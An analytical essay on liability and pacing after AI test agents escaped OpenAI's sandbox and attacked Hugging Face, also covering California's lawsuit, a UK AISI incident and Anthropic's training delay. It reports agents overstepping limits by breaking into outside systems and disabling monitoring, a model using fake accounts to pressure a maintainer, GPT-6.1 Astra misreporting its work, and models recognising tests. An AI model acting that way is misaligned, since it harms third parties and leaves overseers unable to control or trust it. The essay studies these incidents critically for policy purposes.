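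The outside review has limits that matter for assigning responsibility. The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading transcripts of the agents' reasoning, but there were so many that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove anything that was not already public. The review did not cover the training incidents in May or OpenAI's own investigation. It therefore supports the figures for the attack, but the history of missed warnings depends on OpenAI's own account. Since that history reflects badly on OpenAI, there is no obvious reason to think the company exaggerated it.

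### JFrog, Hugging Face and the other companies

JFrog was an upstream supplier of OpenAI's test environment, not of its model. Its software contained previously unreported flaws, and JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight of them (Willison, 2026). A software maker bears some responsibility for security holes, but OpenAI ran this copy of Artifactory itself and decided what would depend on it. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, JFrog did not design the product to stop users from communicating with each other, but OpenAI relied on it to help keep thousands of agents apart. OpenAI was also measuring how good its models are at finding unknown flaws, so it had more reason than most of JFrog's customers to expect the models to find some in the server.

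Other people's carelessness also helped the agents. Hugging Face users had published their credentials, which the agents combined with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left an application accessible without a login, and the agents used it as a base. A court might take some of this into account when dividing a loss. But it would not shift much of the blame, because a break-in is still wrong when security is lax, and Hugging Face was the only company that caught and stopped the agents.

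### California's complaint

State officials reacted faster than federal ones. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena by 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Pennsylvania joined a group of states that demanded more information. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. OpenAI had not released it, and the error suggests that officials closely associate dangerous technology with a launch.

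On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He makes two legal claims:

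- **Public nuisance.** OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on computers connected to the internet.
- **Unfair competition.** OpenAI misled its users and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes.

Bonta's case covers much more than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other alleged targets, including Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites. OpenAI has also warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents allegedly reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*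 (2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies, including a promise of continuous monitoring in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety framework.

The state also says OpenAI obstructed its investigation. Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September, and OpenAI allegedly answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, highlights the accusation that OpenAI withheld details of the full set of incidents. OpenAI's advisers may have contributed to this. According to the company's report, CrowdStrike, a security firm, assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers, so some of the findings may be privileged, though the logs are not.

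Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its testing and end the danger, give up profits from the unlawful practices and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling out his company for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

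The point about other developers would help OpenAI if a court had to decide whether it took reasonable care, but it does not explain why the company restarted the tests on 7 July. Pusateri's second point has some merit, because Bonta relies on several of OpenAI's own publications, including an October disclosure that agents could disable the company's monitoring. A less candid company would have given him less material.

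### Who detected the attack first

The state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. OpenAI's technical report gives a different sequence:

1. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, without knowing whose it was.
2. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data.
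3. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged strange activity on its own servers, where agents were again gaining control.
4. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had seen the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

Hugging Face detected the attack first and had stopped it six days before OpenAI's decisive alert. OpenAI then found its own evidence connecting the two events, and Hugging Face confirmed it. If the technical report is right, the state's account oversimplifies this sequence. But the correction does little to help OpenAI. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and take over a server by early July, so OpenAI knew it was losing control well before Hugging Face had anything to report. That knowledge is worse for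 the company than ignorance, because it made the attack easier to foresee.

### Why the usual claims fit badly

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who *intentionally* gain access to a computer without permission. Even its rule on accidental damage requires intentional access. The agents clearly had no permission, and Wijk and colleagues found some that joined the attack after noting that it was outside their assigned tasks. But an agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to prove intent by OpenAI's employees, who wanted the agents to stay in the sandbox. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI carried on after it knew that an escape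 was likely, but that would be recklessness, which is not enough to make the access intentional. A court could instead extend employers' liability for their staff to agents, but that would be a considerable change in the law.

Negligence requires no intent, but the harm must be foreseeable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a defendant has to foresee only the kind of harm, not the precise way it happens, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk and no excuse for it. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own scheme for registering agents, but this principle is well established in several countries. OpenAI could say that nobody knew about the flaws its agents used, but the principle is a good answer to that defence, because OpenAI only had to foresee that agents built for hacking might get out and attack somebody.

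OpenAI says in its report that it believes the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. Letting them block the agents would have spoiled the test, but OpenAI could presumably have used them just to watch the agents and alert staff to the attack. Since OpenAI already had this technology, a court would probably not consider the precaution too expensive.

Hugging Face might still struggle to recover its losses. American courts generally do not let a business recover purely financial losses caused by someone else's carelessness. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied that rule to businesses that lost trade after a gas leak near Los Angeles. The cost of investigating an attack and replacing credentials may fall under the same rule, unless a court accepts that the agents damaged Hugging Face's property. A contract claim could be easier, because OpenAI was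 a Hugging Face customer and Hugging Face would not have to prove intent or carelessness. Much would depend on the contract's terms, including any cap on liability.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities seems a natural solution. A company that blasts rock beside a town pays for the damage however careful it was, and a hacking test with the safeguards off is similar. But the doctrine normally covers physical harm to people or property, and stolen code may not count. Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability for AI agents as an unsettled question and warn that companies might avoid agents altogether if they cannot manage or insure the risk. Deterring companies in this way seems acceptable in the narrow case of testing hacking ability without safeguards, because only a few companies do it on this scale and they can afford to pay for the consequences.

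### Nuisance and misleading statements

California's claims avoid most of these problems, because the state does not have to prove what any one victim lost. Under California law, a public nuisance is something that harms health or obstructs the use of property and affects a considerable number of people. The harm or obstruction must be substantial and unreasonable. Judges developed the doctrine for problems such as blocked roads and foul water, and they disagree about how far to extend it. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of lawful products.

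The Oklahoma court's objection has less force against OpenAI, which did not sell the agents to anyone. Agents that enter other people's computers are closer to a traditional nuisance, such as smoke drifting onto a neighbour's land. The state's difficulty is that this intrusion has ended. A court orders the *abatement*, or removal, of a nuisance that continues, so Bonta must show that OpenAI's testing is still dangerous. The 80 losses of control support that claim, as do his fears for power grids and hospitals, which *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes from the complaint. OpenAI can answer that it removed Artifactory from the research environment, moved the agents to stronger sandboxes and stopped all work on the prototype on 25 July. A judge may also hesitate to treat fear of a future disaster as a present interference.

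The claim about misleading statements looks more likely to succeed. The attorney general needs to prove only that the statements were likely to deceive the public, not that anyone relied on them. OpenAI's internal records should show whether it monitored its tests as closely as it said. This claim gives developers a reason to keep their safety promises, but also to make fewer or vaguer ones, because a developer that had promised nothing would not have faced it.

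The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court counted every misleading message that reached the public, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. An order changing how OpenAI runs its tests would probably still help outsiders more than any fine, because companies like Hugging Face do not receive the money.

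### Liability instead of new federal rules

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. But legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to use, and few precedents show how careful a developer has to be. Judges usually clarify liability law by deciding cases, which could take years, while AI models change every few months.

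Liability also depends on knowing whom to sue. Hugging Face could not at first identify its attacker. It found a clue that pointed to OpenAI, but might not have if the agents had hidden their activity better. The administration seems to recognise this problem. On 9 October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to a breach at Anthropic by telling developers that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences.

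A demand like this needs a definition of "incident". OpenAI went public on 21 July, a day after it connected its agents to Hugging Face, which is quick by most standards. If the reporting period had started with the server takeover it discovered on 5 July, OpenAI would have been more than two weeks late. It would also have had to warn the public before the attack began. The earlier starting point would be much more useful to potential victims, but would produce many reports of escapes that harmed nobody.

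On 30 September a bipartisan group of senators went further, arguing that both the makers and the users of advanced models should face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Including users makes sense when a business gives an agent reckless instructions or far more access than it needs, since the developer may never see either. It would not change the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was both developer and user. Criminal liability would matter more there, but only if Congress made it a crime to recklessly let an agent break into a system. When Bonta sued, Congress had not passed the broad AI bill before it, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

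### The suit against five companies

In the same week as Bonta's lawsuit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the San Francisco court for a far broader order, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026). The four campaign groups want to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying any more models. They argue that the companies cannot prevent their systems from causing a catastrophe, and that this breaks the state's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's property, including their computers.

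Unlike the attorney general, private groups can use that law only if they have lost money or property themselves. These four groups say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threat from AI. Their argument has precedent, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association that had spent staff time fighting an insurer's policy.

The groups are right that the problem is not confined to OpenAI, and their suit partly answers Pusateri's complaint that the state had singled out his company. But the order they want is broader than the evidence supports. The Hugging Face attack is a good reason to forbid hacking tests in a weak sandbox, but little reason to restrict a model that helps people write emails. A judge who granted the order would also have to decide when each company had become safe enough to start again, and neither nuisance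 nor competition law provides a standard for that.

### The European research exemption

European regulators have a statute written for AI, but it may not apply to tests. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

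The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the companies. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but OpenAI can say that it meant to test in a sandbox and that the agents reached the real world by accident. The exemption makes sense because researchers could hardly complete the Act's paperwork for every experimental model, and hacking tests help developers decide which safeguards a model needs.

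The Commission has two good replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, was a test version of a model that OpenAI also sells, so the exemption may not cover it. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean very little if all testing were exempt. The prototype is the harder case, because it did most of the damage and OpenAI never planned to sell it. If the exemption covers the prototype, a developer would have fewer duties for models it considers too experimental to release than for those it considers ready.

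### When a government body runs the test

Also in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had an accident with another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute is part of a government department and tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It was running the model with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

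Here the developer and the evaluator were different organisations. The institute ran the test, so it controlled internet access and could stop the model. Anthropic had trained the model and could change how later versions behaved. When the institute replayed the scenario, it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful. Clearer instructions would therefore probably not have prevented the attack, and the institute needed a barrier that worked regardless of the model's behaviour. Anthropic put part of the blame on its model. In "An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident" (October 2026), it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

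The organisation running a test should be the first to answer to outsiders for any harm, because it controls the network and can end the run. Under that rule, OpenAI would have to compensate Hugging Face for its losses, and the institute would have had to compensate the software's maintainer if the malicious code had done damage. The developer should answer for anything it knows that the evaluator cannot easily find out. Suppose OpenAI had sent its prototype to an outside evaluator on 7 July without mentioning that similar agents had just taken over a server. If the prototype's agents had then escaped from the evaluator's sandbox, OpenAI should have borne most of the responsibility, even though it was not running the test.

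This division is harder to apply when an evaluator cannot pay for an accident. A government can pay, though taxpayers would then bear part of the cost of testing a private company's product. A small non-profit cannot pay for much, and if it had to share joint and several liability with a company like OpenAI, it would be wise to refuse the most dangerous tests. Developers would then test their own models without outside scrutiny. It would be better for the developer to indemnify an outside evaluator that follows agreed precautions. The evaluator would lose that protection if it left open a connection it had agreed to close.

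Both organisations also investigated their own accidents, and each had an interest in the findings. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour, including experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would need access to the model, which only the developer can give, and someone other than the developer would need to decide what they may examine. Wijk and colleagues could study how OpenAI's agents behaved, but their review did not cover why the company's staff let the tests resume on 7 July.

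## Deciding that a model must wait: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI let its hacking tests resume within days of discovering that its agents had taken over a server. Later in 2026 it became more cautious, pausing a large training run in August and cancelling a finished model in September. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November. As far as outsiders know, no regulator ordered any of these decisions. A company that waits takes most of the loss itself, through lost sales or a smaller lead over its rivals, while other people get much of the benefit.

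### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

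OpenAI had planned to launch a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it cancelled the launch. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, reports Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two respects:

- **Deception.** It did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done.
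- **Scope authorization.** It pressed on with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

These faults are more dangerous together than separately, because users often rely on an agent's own report to learn whether it exceeded its instructions.

OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1 the day before its developer conference, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A rival under the same pressure might have released the model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks OpenAI was right but objects that a private company should not be making such decisions.

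Jackson also points out that the previous version had risks too. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already public, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Being no worse than its predecessor would therefore have been a low standard for GPT-6.1.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, less than ten weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI had said it would keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings, so it was trying to correct the model's behaviour without starting again. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI said that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. The best evidence that the correction worked would be both models' scores on the same tests of honesty and permission. These would preferably be new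 tests run by an outside evaluator, because a model trained to pass particular tests may learn to behave well only in those situations.

### Anthropic's three measures

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced three separate restrictions in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, from November to January |
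| Waiting period | Using a new frontier model for research into more capable models | The same research with older models | 14 days for each new model, as an experiment |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Until filters against misuse improve |

*Pretraining* is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Amodei said the delay would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and to protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). He said no incident had prompted the delay.

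Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This could set back its model development more than the six-week delay, because starting a training run in January would not recover the research those people would have done.

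Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. An auditor with access to the training schedule and computing records would provide better assurance than Amodei's word or the hope that a whistleblower would come forward.

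### Why six weeks may delay dangerous AI by two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put Anthropic's measures into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

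In the group's model, companies use AI to help with research, the research produces better ways of building AI, and the more capable AI speeds up further research. Anthropic's delay interrupts only one part of this loop. Its researchers keep working with the models they already have, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned by then. The main loss is six weeks of help from the new model.

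A simplified calculation with made-up numbers shows how small that loss can be. If the new model would make research 5% faster, then after 42 days without it the company would be behind by 5% of 42 days' work, or about 2 days. If the model would double the speed of research, the company would be behind by 42 days' work at the old speed, which would take 21 days to make up at the new speed. The same six-week wait therefore sets the company back much further once AI does most of the research.

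The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait for each model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that if this longer wait started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and finds 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day one. It explains that the delays are limited because researchers would meanwhile use the best model already available to them, which is only slightly behind.

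These estimates all come from one model and are very uncertain. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for a developer that pauses large training runs. It may catch up with where it would have been, or it may resume at its old rate and stay behind by the full length of the pause. The AI Futures estimate is close to the first. If the second is nearer the truth, Anthropic's next model will be six weeks late and Anthropic will not make up the delay, while its rivals will have kept working during the pause.

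The estimate also measures only speed. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, the delay may be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow the field at all.

### What it costs to wait alone

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it.

Suppose two developers, A and B, share a market worth 100. They get 50 each if both race or both wait, but if only one waits, it gets 30 and its rival gets 70. A serious accident with either company's model would cost each of them 100, through lost customers and new restrictions. The chance of an accident is 20% if both race, 18% if only one waits and 10% if both wait. After subtracting the expected cost of accidents, the pay-offs are:

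| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 40, B 40 | A 12, B 52 |
| **A races** | A 52, B 12 | A 30, B 30 |

Both companies are better off if both wait than if both race. But A gains by racing whatever B does, because it gets 52 rather than 40 if B waits, and 30 rather than 12 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race. A company that waits alone gives up 18 and lowers the chance of an accident by only two percentage points.

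A penalty of more than 18 for racing, or a reward of the same size for waiting, would make waiting the better choice for both. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", depends on such rewards. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this but argues that Anthropic also leads its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still far too low.

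Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster, but the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and one morning's price is weak evidence of what the delay will cost. Anthropic could also afford to wait more easily than most companies because it had just raised $81 billion in its stock market flotation (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

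### Who can make a company wait

A safety framework is supposed to settle when a model must wait, before anyone knows how much money the delay will cost. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra instead failed on honesty and on staying within its permissions, so OpenAI needed judgement as well as thresholds to hold back its release.

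Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is when a commitment to wait matters most. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic's current leaders therefore chose the November delay, and they could decide differently next time.

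OpenAI's board has a formal power to stop a model's release through a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, under terms the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025. But the committee can act only if it learns about a problem in time, and in July even OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about the agents' message board.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a less direct power. According to an October 2026 report in Fortune, the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so a delay should not cost them money. But the trustees choose directors, who would have to overrule the chief executive. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so outside shareholders have little power to force Anthropic to release a model and could not force it to wait.

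Employees often know about a problem first, as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-6.1. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. An employee who gets no answer can resign, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic over safety. Resignations can embarrass a company, but they also remove the people most likely to object to its next decision.

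### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR examined the claim in "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report", published on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

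METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with enough access can therefore check whether a company has described its evidence fairly and whether its conclusion follows from that evidence.

METR could not confirm that the models were safe in themselves. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A model may pass a test because it behaves well or because it recognises the test. In the UK institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation.

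The training delay looks more useful in light of METR's reasoning than it does from the estimate of 2 to 3 days. If the risk is low mainly because today's models are limited, that reassurance is weaker for a more capable model, so Anthropic should have better evidence about alignment before it trains one. It is doubtful that six weeks is enough to find this evidence, but Anthropic says it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress.

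The review also appeared about three months after the date it assessed. Amodei wants the law to require *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, and says Anthropic has begun to work with some. They could raise a concern before a training run starts, but they would need the right to publish their disagreement, and a company should not be able to remove them for doing so.

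### What state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some voluntary promises enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models before releasing them, and send summaries to the state when they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

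OpenAI now has two overlapping documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, addresses legal requirements such as SB 53, while its *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices that go beyond them. California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety promises gives the company's lawyers a reason to limit the commitments in the legally binding document.

SB 53 also defines an incident quite narrowly. The definition covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and deception by a model if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent's theft of data from another company may fall outside both.

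New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Its main duties apply from January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to changes that removed this ban, so the law mainly requires disclosure.

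Illinois's rule adds an audit. For decisions like the one about GPT-6.1, an auditor would be most useful if it could compare a developer's promises with its internal test results as well as its published summaries.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. The defence might have persuaded more companies to accept inspection, but injured people would have lost out whenever a certifier missed a danger, and developers could have looked for the most lenient certifier.

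Amodei rejects that exchange. He argues that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, that courts should divide responsibility according to fault, and that states should mostly be free to go further than a federal law. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but cannot ensure safety on its own.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not give officials a general power to hold back a dangerous model. In Europe, the AI Act's powers over general-purpose models already apply, although legislators postponed its duties for high-risk systems.

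### Slowing down together

The two-firm example illustrates the basic argument for a coordinated slowdown, which is that each company can accept a delay if it knows that the other will wait too. Amodei proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and impose the 60-to-90-day waiting period. The law would also let the government block a training run or release that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this blocking power, although he expects officials to face judgement calls that the current science of risk assessment cannot settle.

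The AI Futures Project suggests rules that would be easier to measure. Developers might have to use at least 70% of their computing power for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Alternatively, they might be allowed to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check that they complied.

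OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help but warn that companies could game it by building a capable model that scores badly on the measure.

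OpenAI says it will work with other developers on voluntary standards with or without government support. The developers' lawyers may limit these standards, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A law requiring all developers to wait would avoid this problem.

Critics reply that a slowdown would entrench the leading companies. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. The criticism applies best to audits and risk assessments, which cost a small company a larger share of its income. It applies less to the waiting period, which restricts only a company with a significantly more capable model and gives the others time to catch up. Exempting small developers would meet part of the objection. SB 53, for example, exempts companies with annual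 revenue of $500 million or less from its heaviest duties.

The other reply is that American companies would lose ground to China. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He opposes a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project answers that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less advanced models to copy or steal. But it thinks making superintelligence safe will require many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. It would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement with China.

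On these figures, a wait of two or three months seems acceptable even if China does nothing, especially if developers use the time to secure their models against theft. A pause of several years would need China's agreement, which companies could not arrange among themselves.

### What the polls measure

Most Americans seem to want slower development. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's November comparison of surveys.

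Those answers do not measure trust in OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone may think AI is moving too fast and still trust one company more than its rivals, or may welcome a delay without believing the company's explanation for it. Both polls also came before Anthropic's announcement. To find out whether delaying a model increases trust in a company, pollsters would need to ask about each company by name before and after it decides to wait, and check whether respondents had heard about the decision.
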